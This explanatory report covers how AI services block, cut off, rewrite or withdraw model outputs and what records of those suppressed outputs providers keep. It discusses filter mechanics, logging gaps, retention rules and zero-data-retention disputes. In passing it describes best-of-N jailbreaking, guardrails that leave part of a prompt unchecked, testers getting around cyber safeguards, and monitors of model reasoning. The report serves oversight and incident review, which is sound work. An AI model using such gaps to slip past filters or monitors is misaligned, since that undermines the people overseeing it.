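# Keeping blocked and rewritten AI outputs as evidence for oversight and incident review

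## What a suppressed output is and why anyone would keep it

AI services usually run safety checks that are separate from the model that writes the answers. These checks can block an answer, cut it short or replace it before the user sees it. The original then exists only on the company's computers, if it exists at all. Someone has to decide whether to store these originals, for how long, and who may read them. Safety researchers and accident investigators could learn from them, but so could a thief, and some contain private information about people.

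Suppose a user outside OpenAI's programme for vetted security researchers asks the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol to combine several software flaws into one working attack. OpenAI trains the model to decline such requests, but this time it starts to answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) scan the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern suggesting that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output and runs a second check on the content. If that check finds nothing wrong, the output resumes. Here it confirms the harm, so the system blocks the rest. The user sees the answer stop and can retry the prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a similar system for Claude Fable 5, in which a less capable model answers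 instead by default and the user sees a notice about the switch.

OpenAI now has a draft and must decide what to do with it. The draft may be several paragraphs of attack code or only a fragment, because the classifiers trigger when the model may be about to produce something harmful.

### The terms

A *suppressed output* is text, an image or an action that a model produced and the service then blocked, cut off, rewrote or withdrew. The attack code above is one example. For GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, OpenAI added a monitor that inspects the model's written reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. If the monitor stops a command from running, that command is also a suppressed output.

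By this definition, a blocked or rewritten output counts as suppressed whether or not anyone tells the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison relays a June 2026 Wired report about a safeguard on Fable 5 that limited the model's usefulness on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the person asking. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after an outcry. Users who don't know that an answer was rewritten have no reason to ask what the original was.

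Many blocks leave no suppressed output because the safeguard acts on the request. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that looks for suspected child sexual abuse material only in the images users send to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud service. It does not filter the models' answers, so its blocks come before any answer exists. Billing for Fable 5 depends on whether the answer had started. If a block comes midway through, Anthropic charges for the words the model had already streamed.

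An *output filter* is a separate program, often a classifier, that checks a model's answer and can block or change it. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect dangerous requests or harmful outputs. OpenAI's filter has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, then a slower model trained for the job matches the answer to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

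A *flagged output* is one that a classifier marked as a possible violation, whether or not the user received it. Anthropic lists its detection models, which flag content, separately from its safety filters, which may block a response. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about mixing pesticides, the user receives the full answer, and a classifier flags it for review the next day. That answer is flagged but not suppressed. Any dangerous information in it has already been released, unlike the attack code.

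The *provider* supplies the model and the *deployer* builds or runs a service with it. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Claude, Anthropic is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The two may hold different records of the same event. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives a sample of what a deployer's software receives after a block: the text up to the cut-off, a category such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. The response arrives with a success code, so a bank that monitored only its error rate would miss the block.

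A *log* is the record a system writes as it runs. An ordinary conversation log might contain only what the user typed and what the user saw, which after a block could be just the notice. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a much fuller activity log that contains the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters. An investigator with such a log could see the draft, the classifier's result and the final message side by side. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two uses for logs of a deployed model, checking that the system stays within approved bounds and working out what happened when somebody alleges harm.

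The *retention period* is how long a record is kept before routine deletion. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

### Refusals and blocks

In a *refusal*, the model itself declines the request. A user asks for the attack, the model replies that it can't help, and there is no harmful answer to store.

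The software's labels make it easy to confuse a classifier's block with a refusal the model writes itself. Anthropic's developer interface labels a classifier's block a "refusal", while the model's own refusal arrives as text with no special label. In an earlier Anthropic guide to billing for Fable 5, both are labeled "refusal", and a separate category field shows which classifier fired. A deployer who counts "refusals" over a few months could therefore be counting only classifier blocks or a mixture of both, depending on which description fits the software at the time.

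A refusal and a block are evidence of different things. A refusal shows that the model's training worked on that request, whereas a block shows that the model did not decline and that a filter classed what it wrote as harmful. Google Cloud states in its documentation that filters are a barrier to harmful output and do not directly influence the model's behaviour. An attacker who gets past the filter therefore reaches the same model that wrote the blocked output.

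OpenAI measures the model's own responses separately from the safeguards that come after them. On test prompts about severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol by itself avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time. A later safeguard would have to catch the other 5.7%. Because these were test prompts, 5.7% is not the rate at which real users get such drafts. But a company that recorded only refusals would have no record of these unsafe answers.

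### Reasons to keep the draft

One reason to keep suppressed outputs comes from industries where accidents can kill people. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but were stopped in time, because the same fault may not be caught next time. A commentary in Apolitical applies the idea to AI in government. It argues that a near miss shows that an error reached the point where harm was possible before something, or somebody who happened to notice, stopped it, and does not prove that the process was safe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that mature high-risk fields build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

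The law mostly does not fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in use and found that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also accepts near harm. California's SB 53 falls in between, since it covers a few events that raise the risk of catastrophe before anyone is hurt. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses a separate word, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Our user's attack code might well be a hazard, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU Act, so the Act's duty to report such incidents would not bring it to a regulator's attention.

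OpenAI's reasoning suggests that not every block is a near miss. In biology, the company worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer of defence, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. On that view, one blocked paragraph looks like a false alarm, while a run of blocked drafts from the same account is worth investigating. Someone still needs the drafts, or at least a record of them, to tell a false alarm from a real threat.

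The second reason is that drafts may reveal a *disposition*, meaning a model's tendency to produce a kind of output under given conditions. If a new version of a model keeps writing working attack code for requests that the old version declined, the drafts would show the change, while the delivered answers might all look fine. It is harder to know how much anyone can infer from the drafts, because the filter determines which ones are kept and filters make mistakes.

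Those mistakes are the third reason to keep suppressed outputs. A harmless output that a filter blocks is a *false positive*, and false positives are not rare. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, written for an older model, warns that filters meant for weapons-related content can react to strings of encoded data, including the routine identifiers that version-control software generates. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 was moved to a weaker model.

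The question alone shows that the protein block was an error. The draft becomes useful when the question is ambiguous. For example, the answer to a request for help with a crashing network tool might be a repair or an exploit. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. An outsider can't tell from the tenfold figure alone how much of the increase was dangerous. To find out, somebody would have to read some of what the filter stopped.

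Outsiders can also check a filter by attacking it. OpenAI gave private testing firms and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, live access to the classifiers' labels and the blocking model's reasoning. The institute found ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, so stored drafts may not be the best way to find deliberate attacks. But testers' prompts can't show how the filter treats the millions of people who are not attacking it.

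### Reasons not to keep it

Drafts can contain private information. A model answering a question about a divorce or a diagnosis tends to repeat the details. The private material may also come from something the user didn't type. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and connected services. A draft based on somebody's inbox could include the names and personal problems of people who have never used the service. Companies can mask names, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data masked in this way.

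Masking also doesn't make dangerous content safer, since attack code still works after the user's name is removed. A store of drafts that a filter blocked as high-risk also leaves out most of the harmless traffic. A thief who copied it would get outputs that the model's training and the filter are meant to withhold, without having to trick either. The harm would depend on the drafts. Many will be incomplete or wrong, and some will contain information available in a library, but the company would have to guard the whole collection as if the most dangerous draft were complete and correct.

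Opposing parties in a lawsuit can demand records that a company keeps, as happened with stored ChatGPT conversations in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The AI Incident Database cites liability to explain why companies share so few incident records, since cataloguing incidents means documenting harm, and a claim for damages requires harm. A blocked draft has usually hurt nobody, but a person injured by a similar answer that got through could use blocked drafts to argue that the company knew what its model could produce. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to delete the drafts, but it is also perhaps the strongest reason for the injured person to want them kept, and a decision about keeping them has to weigh both interests.

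### What a company could store

The options run from everything to nothing, and they differ in what a later reader could do with the result.

- Keep everything: prompts, drafts, delivered answers and filter results, until the retention period ends. Ezell and colleagues recommend complete records by default for an initial period, with an extension if an investigation needs it. They would also allow longer storage where the stakes are higher, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money. This creates the largest store of private material.

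- Keep only flagged records. The store is much smaller and contains the cases the filter caught. It has nothing on harmful answers that the filter missed, because nothing marked them.

- Keep flagged records and a random sample of all other traffic as well. The sample gives a view of what the filter let through. OpenAI has done something related for forecasting: it drew past ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, leaving out users who had not allowed this use of their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. At that rate a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain, on average, less than one violation (10,000 × 8.6 / 100,000 = 0.86), so a modest sample can't replace the flagged records for studying rare harms.

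- Keep only scores and categories, such as the classifier's number, the label "cyber", the time and the model version. The text goes. Analysts can still count blocks and notice a sudden jump, but they can't reread a case to see whether the filter got it right.

- Keep nothing once the service has responded. The nearest existing arrangement is *zero data retention*, under which a provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions.

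A company can also switch options as a record ages, for example by keeping the full text for a month and then only the score. Deployers have fewer options. The bank with the Claude assistant can store only the text up to the cut-off, the category and the explanation, because that is all Anthropic sends it.

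## How an answer is suppressed and what record is left

How much a deployer can store depends on when a filter acts. Amazon Bedrock is a useful example because AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents it in detail. Companies use Bedrock to run models from several developers, and they can add a *guardrail*, a set of filters they configure themselves. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer and the guardrail checks that too. The service then delivers the answer unchanged, replaces it with a message the company wrote in advance, or masks parts of it.

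Suppose a pharmacy runs a customer assistant on Bedrock. A customer asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for his back. The pharmacy's software sends the model the question and the warfarin leaflet, which warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

### Blocked prompts

If the guardrail blocks the question itself, the customer sees the prepared message. There is no suppressed output, and AWS charges the pharmacy for the check but not for the model.

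AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* has a sample in which a company has banned the topic of heavy metal and a user asks for a playlist of heavy metal songs. The response contains a prepared apology and a count of zero *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It also includes a *trace*, a list of what the filters found and did, because the company turned on tracing. The trace shows that the topic filter blocked "Heavy metal" and that the guardrail checked 39 of the prompt's 72 characters. The company left the other 33, an instruction to answer only with a list of songs, outside the check. A prompt that passes a guardrail may therefore contain text that the guardrail never checked.

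Nobody can tell from such a record how the model would have answered. The pharmacy could resend the prompt with the filter off, but the model might not give the answer it would have given the first time.

### Blocked answers

Suppose the question passes and the model writes, "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists a filter called a *contextual grounding check*, which looks for claims in an answer that the source documents don't support. The check catches the mistake, and the customer sees an apology instead. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, the part of the trace named "modelOutput" contains the blocked draft. If the pharmacy has not turned on tracing, the response it receives does not include the draft.

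Other providers return less. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, when a filter blocks a Gemini model's answer, it returns its scores but leaves the text field empty, so the developer has no text to check the scores against. In Google's sample, the blocked answer scores 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous and 0.43 for how severe the harm would be.

When a Gemini prompt or answer is blocked, developers using the interface described in Google's *Safety settings* get only an error. The error code "safety" covers both cases, so they can't tell whether the model wrote anything. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that on Azure OpenAI, by contrast, a blocked prompt produces an error, while a blocked answer comes back as a successful response with the label "content_filter" and usually no text.

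Records can differ even within Bedrock. Anthropic's classifiers still run when a customer uses Claude Fable 5 there. In a sample from AWS, the customer receives an empty answer after one of these classifiers blocks a request. So the pharmacy might be able to read every draft that its own guardrail blocked but none that Anthropic's classifiers blocked.

### Answers cut off midway

Many services *stream* an answer, sending it in pieces as the model writes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter a stream. In the default mode, the guardrail checks each piece before releasing it. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends pieces immediately and checks them in the background, then blocks later pieces if it finds a problem.

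A cut-off answer can have a beginning that the customer read, a part that the filter held back, and an ending that the model never wrote. If the last stored words are "Many people take ibuprofen for back pain", a reviewer can't tell whether the model would have warned about warfarin in the next sentence.

Deployers can also lose the parts of an answer that did exist. Bedrock sends the trace only with the last piece of a stream, so a program that closes the connection early would miss it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial text as incomplete, and to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the block, or clear the conversation, before continuing. This is sensible advice for keeping a chatbot working, but a deployer that follows it without first saving a copy loses both the partial text and the question that led to it.

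### Masked words and what stays in the logs

Masking removes particular details and delivers the rest of the answer. In AWS's sample, the guardrail replaces a person's name and email address with the placeholders {NAME} and {EMAIL}. The response has the same status label as a block, "guardrail_intervened", so a company that counts that label would count blocked prompts, blocked answers and masked answers together.

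To tell them apart, the company has to read the trace, which contains the answer before masking and each detail the filter detected. AWS says to treat the trace as sensitive and not to log it alongside ordinary responses.

Bedrock customers can also turn on *invocation logging*, which copies requests and responses to the customer's own storage. It is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Prowler, which sells cloud-security software, reported that these logs still contain sensitive text after a guardrail has blocked or masked it. In its example, the delivered answer has a placeholder instead of a credit card number, but the log's "modelOutput" field has the full number.

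Prowler has a product to sell, but AWS confirms most of this. AWS states that all content its guardrails block appears as plain text in the invocation logs if the customer has enabled them. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* adds that masking does not apply to these logs and that the logged request is always the original. (PII is personally identifiable information.) AWS is less explicit about masked answers in the logs. The best evidence for those is Prowler's example, which fits AWS's description of the trace.

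A pharmacy that relied on masking to keep card numbers out of its systems could therefore be collecting them in its logs. Those logs might also hold the only remaining copy of a draft that someone needs to investigate a mistake. AWS suggests masking the logs with a separate tool or turning logging off. The logs also omit calls made through certain other Bedrock connections. Requests or answers larger than 100 kilobytes need a second storage service, so a pharmacy that had not set one up could lose the longest conversations. These are the customer's own logs, which are separate from anything AWS keeps to detect abuse.

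### Rewritten answers

A deployer can have the model try again instead of showing the customer an apology. After the grounding check blocks the bad advice, the pharmacy's software could send the question again with an instruction to follow the leaflet closely. This time the model writes, "Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before he takes any." The guardrail lets this answer through.

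Bedrock's log would contain two calls with different request numbers. The caller can tag each call, and AWS notes that these tags are the only part of a log entry the caller supplies. If the pharmacy doesn't give both calls the same tag, a reviewer has to guess from the times and wording that they belong together. If the pharmacy's software edits the draft itself instead of asking the model again, Bedrock's log has the draft but not the version the customer read.

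A log that contains only delivered text would show a customer asking a risky question about warfarin and getting careful, correct advice. A reader would conclude that the model handles warfarin questions well, even though its original answer was that the customer's father could go ahead.

Over many conversations, the delivered text can greatly understate how often the model is wrong. Suppose 1,000 customers ask similar questions and the model gets 40 wrong. The filter catches 38 of the 40, and the second attempts are all correct. Only 2 of the 1,000 delivered answers are wrong, or 0.2%, while the model's error rate before filtering is 4%, 20 times as high.

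If the filter stopped working, customers would be exposed to the higher, unfiltered rate. When the filtering system on Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, Microsoft delivers the answer unfiltered and adds an error marker to the response. A company that had studied only delivered answers would then have no warning of what was about to reach its customers. Redpanda sells a gateway between AI agents and the models they use. According to its *Review Blocked Requests*, the gateway instead rejects a request if it can't complete its own check.

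### Requests passed to another model

Developers who build on Claude can turn on an automatic switch to another model after a block, like the one Fable 5 users see. Anthropic records the switch with a marker in the response naming the model that stopped, the model that took over and the category of the block. A usage record also lists each attempt with its token count.

If the answer was streaming, the second model continues from the text already sent, so a single answer can contain text from both models, with the marker at the point where the text switches. If it wasn't streaming, Anthropic leaves the first model's partial text out of the response and the second model starts from the beginning. The usage record still counts the omitted tokens, so a developer could learn that Claude Fable 5 wrote 300 tokens before the block without being able to read any of them.

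For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic may send further messages in that conversation straight to the second model. These later turns have no switch marker because no model declined anything. A researcher who searched only for markers would miss them and might attribute Claude Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Each response has a field for the model that answered, so researchers can avoid this mistake if the deployer stores that field with the text.

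### Answers withdrawn after display

Azure OpenAI also has an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the user before checking it. Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The deployer's application then has to remove what is already on the screen.

In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song and the service starts streaming them. It then reports a match with protected material somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056, counting from the start of the prompt. The stream stops, but by then the user has had time to read or copy the lyrics.

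The deployer's software removes the text, so Microsoft's signal alone isn't proof that the removal took place. A useful record would contain the text and the times it appeared and disappeared. In the pharmacy's case, bad advice shown for half a second is close to a near miss, but the customer may have acted on it if it was shown for two minutes.

### Agent actions stopped before execution

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can also order repeat prescriptions. To place an order, the model writes a *tool call*, an instruction that names the tool and gives details such as the drug and the number of tablets. Other software then carries it out. If a check stops a tool call for 900 tablets that should have been for 90, no order is placed, so a log of completed orders would have no entry for it. Even a full record of the blocked call couldn't show what would have happened if it had gone through,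 such as whether the supplier would have queried the quantity.

The pharmacy can't rely on its Bedrock guardrail for this check. A guardrail attached in the usual way through Bedrock's conversation interface does not evaluate the details that the model puts into a tool call. In AWS's example, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the filter doesn't mask the address. The pharmacy would need a separate program that checks orders and keeps its own record.

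Redpanda's gateway acts one step earlier, on the agent's request to the model. If a guardrail blocks the request or the answer, the agent normally receives an error and its software records the turn as failed, so that the block doesn't look like an ordinary reply in the transcript. If the gateway ran the check itself, a separate audit log records the guardrail's name and marks the call "Denied" or "Masked". If Bedrock ran it, the audit log doesn't attribute the block to the guardrail, and an investigator has to look in the transcript.

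### A minimum useful record

The table below uses the warfarin exchange to show what a record needs. It covers the case where the grounding check blocked the first answer and the software asked again. The figures are invented, but Bedrock can supply this kind of data. According to AWS's *apply-guardrail*, the grounding check scores each answer and fails it if the score is below a threshold the company has chosen.

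| Field | Entry for the warfarin question | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The customer's question, the pharmacy's instructions and the warfarin leaflet | Did the model ignore the leaflet, or did it never receive it? |
| Original output | "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." | What did the model get wrong, and was the filter right to block it? |
| Delivered output | "Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before he takes any." | What advice could the customer have acted on? |
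| Model version | Assistant model, release 2.1 | Which model should the pharmacy test for the same mistake? |
| Filter version | Leaflet guardrail, version 4 | Which settings led to the block? |
| Score | Grounding, 0.12 | Was this a clear catch or a narrow one? |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Why did this score lead to a block? |
| Action | Blocked, then regenerated once | Did the customer ever see the first answer? |
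| Time | 3 November 2026: blocked at 14:02:11, replacement delivered at 14:02:15 | Did this happen before or after a change to the model, filter or leaflet? |

A score means little unless the record also names the kind of check, because a low score is a bad sign on a grounding check but a high score is a bad sign on Google's filters. For violence, hate and similar categories, Bedrock gives a confidence level in words instead of a number. In a sample from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter detects violence with low confidence. The filter would still block the text at its highest strength, and AWS suggests a lower strength for a company that wants to let such text through. A reviewer would therefore need the strength setting as well as the word "low" to work out why one company blocked the text and another delivered it.

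That sample also shows why the action needs its own field. The company had set the filter only to report what it found, so the output was flagged but still went to the user. A record of a suppressed output could contain the same entries in every field except the action.

A blank score can also mean either that the filter found nothing or that it never ran, and on Azure only the error marker distinguishes the two. Bedrock's checking tool can return every result or only those on which the guardrail intervened. A pharmacy that wanted to study answers that barely passed would have to request every result.

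The filter version is probably the least reliable entry in the table. A numbered version of a Bedrock guardrail records only the customer's settings. AWS periodically updates the underlying classifiers, and the updates take effect automatically. Version 4 might therefore block the warfarin answer in November and allow it in January, even though the pharmacy has changed nothing. With the time of the event, an investigator can at least ask AWS which classifier was running. Google Cloud ties each of its configurable filters to a model version and does not change the filter after release, so the model version identifies both the model and the filter.

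On Bedrock, the pharmacy could assemble the whole record only if it had planned to. A standard log entry has fields for the time, the model, the request and the response, but not for the guardrail version, score or threshold. The pharmacy's software chooses the guardrail version when it makes the call, so it can save that number itself. The score and the draft come from the trace, which belongs in more tightly controlled storage, linked to the log entry by the request number. An accident investigator would probably ask for more, such as the earlier turns of the conversation.

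### Protecting the record from changes

The company that ran the model usually also holds the record, and it may have reasons to want it changed. One protection is an *append-only log*, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them.

Another is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash. A company can chain its entries by calculating each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

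hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

Here H is the hash calculation. If somebody later rewrites entry 1 to show that the model gave the right advice, hash 1 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company also needs to give the latest hash to an outsider from time to time.

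Hashes can also stand in for text that a company doesn't want to keep. To remember which model took over a conversation, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation so far instead of the messages. It can recognise the same conversation when the next message arrives, but nobody could read the conversation from the hash. A company could do the same with suppressed outputs, keeping the hashes in the permanent log and the drafts elsewhere. It could then delete a draft on schedule without breaking the chain. Hashing doesn't protect short, predictable text, because a thief could hash every possible card number until one matched.

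A matching hash shows only that the entry hasn't changed since the company hashed it. If the pharmacy's software saved the second answer in the field meant for the first, the hash would still match even though the text was wrong.

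## How long providers keep these records and who may read them

Reviewers can't use a record after the provider deletes it, even if nobody could have altered it. How long the provider keeps a record depends on the model, the contract and the cloud service through which the customer bought access. A provider might keep a blocked draft for two years in one account and delete the same draft within seconds in another.

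### The published periods

Anthropic's retention periods of two years for flagged conversations and seven years for classifier scores date back to a page from 2024. Under the rules it published then, Anthropic deleted ordinary prompts and outputs within 28 days for business customers and within 90 days for consumers. The seven-year period for scores applied to all its products, and it kept material attached to user feedback for ten years.

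The current version for consumers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, covers the Claude Free, Pro and Max plans. If automated safety systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Both periods also appear in the earlier version, but the seven years now apply to flagged chats, and the period for feedback has been cut to five years. A user can delete an ordinary chat at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days.

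A provider can therefore keep a score five years longer than the text it rates, so someone investigating a chat in its fourth year might find only the score.

Businesses have different rules, mainly for what Anthropic calls *covered models* (Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later versions of both). Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stores every prompt and output from these models for 30 days, or longer if its systems flag them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out separate rules for each developer's models on Amazon's service.

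The table gives the rules as they stood in early December 2026. A dash means the rule doesn't cover that point. The Google and Microsoft rows cover only the Claude models those companies offer, not Google's Gemini or OpenAI's models on Azure. Anthropic sets the 30 days for those Claude models.

| Service | Ordinary outputs | Flagged outputs | Classifier scores | Human review | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
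| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged | – | Legal duties, disputes, policy enforcement |
| Claude covered models from Anthropic | 30 days | Longer, no limit given | – | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Legal duties; Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (explained below) |
| Other Claude models under zero data retention (ZDR) | No storage after the response | Up to 2 years | Some storage, no period given | – | Legal duties; features that need storage |
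| OpenAI's API under ZDR | No storage after the response | No storage after the response | OpenAI receives a category and severity | None by OpenAI staff | Images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | – | AWS staff may review flagged traffic | ZDR until 31 December 2026 for eligible customers |
| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | No storage for abuse detection | Up to 30 days | – | – | ZDR on request |
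| Claude covered models run by Google Cloud | 30 days, in Google's cloud | – | – | – | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Claude covered models on Microsoft Foundry | 30 days | Longer, no limit given | – | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to follow |

The two Bedrock rows show that the records AWS keeps can depend on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flagged. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, AWS has no copy of it. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, so someone could still find a missed answer during that time.

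### Does a blocked draft count as an output?

None of these rules mentions suppressed outputs. Anthropic stores outputs "generated by" covered models, which seems to include drafts that a filter then blocked. AWS keeps "all traffic" for Claude Fable 5 but doesn't state whether that includes answers that the customer's own guardrail blocked. OpenAI promises ZDR customers that it will not keep "model responses", which could mean whatever the model wrote or only what the customer received.

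Suppose Fable 5 had written the attack code in the opening example for a business customer. If Anthropic treats the block as a flag, it may keep the draft for longer than 30 days. If it treats the draft as an ordinary output, it deletes the draft after 30 days. If "output" means only what the service delivered, there may be no draft to delete.

The first reading seems the most likely, since a classifier that blocks an answer has already classified it as harmful. But Anthropic's rule refers to content flagged by its "automated trust and safety systems" and doesn't connect that phrase to the classifiers that interrupt an answer. The first reading, which treats every block as a flag, would also disadvantage harmless users. A consumer whose innocent question about protein triggered the filter could have that chat stored for two years, while a chat that triggered nothing is removed within a month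 of deletion.

On consumer plans, the two-year rule clearly covers an answer that reached the user and that a classifier flagged the next day. A reader can therefore learn more from the published periods about how long providers keep harmful answers that reached users than about how long they keep those that a filter caught.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Anthropic now calls its original form of zero data retention (ZDR) "legacy" ZDR. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement covers particular organisations and functions, so users can fall outside it by accident. For example, an employer's ZDR agreement doesn't protect a developer who signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a personal account.

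Some features need storage to work. Anthropic keeps the contents of batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days, and it keeps uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. It warns legacy zero data retention (ZDR) customers not to rely on the system to block their use of such features. A hospital with a ZDR agreement could process patient letters as a batch and have Anthropic store them for 29 days.

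Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers Claude Code for large organisations, also makes an exception for misuse that allows the company to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers to enforce its rules. In practice, legacy ZDR at Anthropic therefore resembles keeping only flagged records, and it has the same gap where the filter missed something.

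OpenAI uses the same name, "zero data retention" (ZDR), for a different promise. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI staff do not receive a ZDR customer's content even when a safety system flags it. The one exception it lists is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's advice to businesses, describes ZDR as one name for several separate promises. The two companies' treatment of flagged text is an example, since two contracts that both promise "zero data retention" can differ by up to two years in how long that text is kept.

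### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Businesses that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data storage, whichever cloud service they used. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its simplest example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of 300 works is

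1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. A system that checks each request and then forgets it sees 300 separate questions, almost all of which failed. A system that can compare them sees somebody trying the same thing over and over. Most of the evidence is in the failures, and many of those failures will be refusals or suppressed outputs. This is probably the best argument for storing blocked material for at least a few weeks.

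Anthropic also mentions espionage by states and data extortion, where criminals steal files and demand money. The requests in these cases may look nothing alike. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student could ask either question, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

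The argument supports storing records for some period, but it doesn't by itself support 30 days. An attacker who sent one variation a day would take ten months to send 300 and would still have a 78% chance of success, but a 30-day store would never contain more than 30 of the variations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic asks for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing for 30 days specifically. In July the rule still referred readers to an Anthropic technical white paper on the threats involved, which may give a fuller argument. Any retention period is a compromise, because a longer one would catch slower attackers but also keep more private material in storage.

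In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

### What customers objected to

Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) were being asked to give it up for the models they most wanted. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that most of the businesses Anthropic consulted accepted the security argument. Their problem was having to vouch for one more company if the provider stored data. A bank, for example, would have to tell its customers about the new arrangement, change contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data.

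The other objection was about who would review the alerts. Many of these businesses operate under rules about who may see confidential legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They wanted a person to look at serious alerts, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks, including European data protection law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says only that storage by the provider is "awkward to sign off" under the same law. The second description fits Anthropic's account better, since the customer concerns it describes were largely about contracts, notices and internal approval. These are obstacles even where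 storage would be lawful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its customers as reasonable and now satisfied, but it changed the rule within three months, which suggests that the pressure was considerable.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report. The system looks for patterns across related interactions, while OpenAI still promises zero retention. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first testers.

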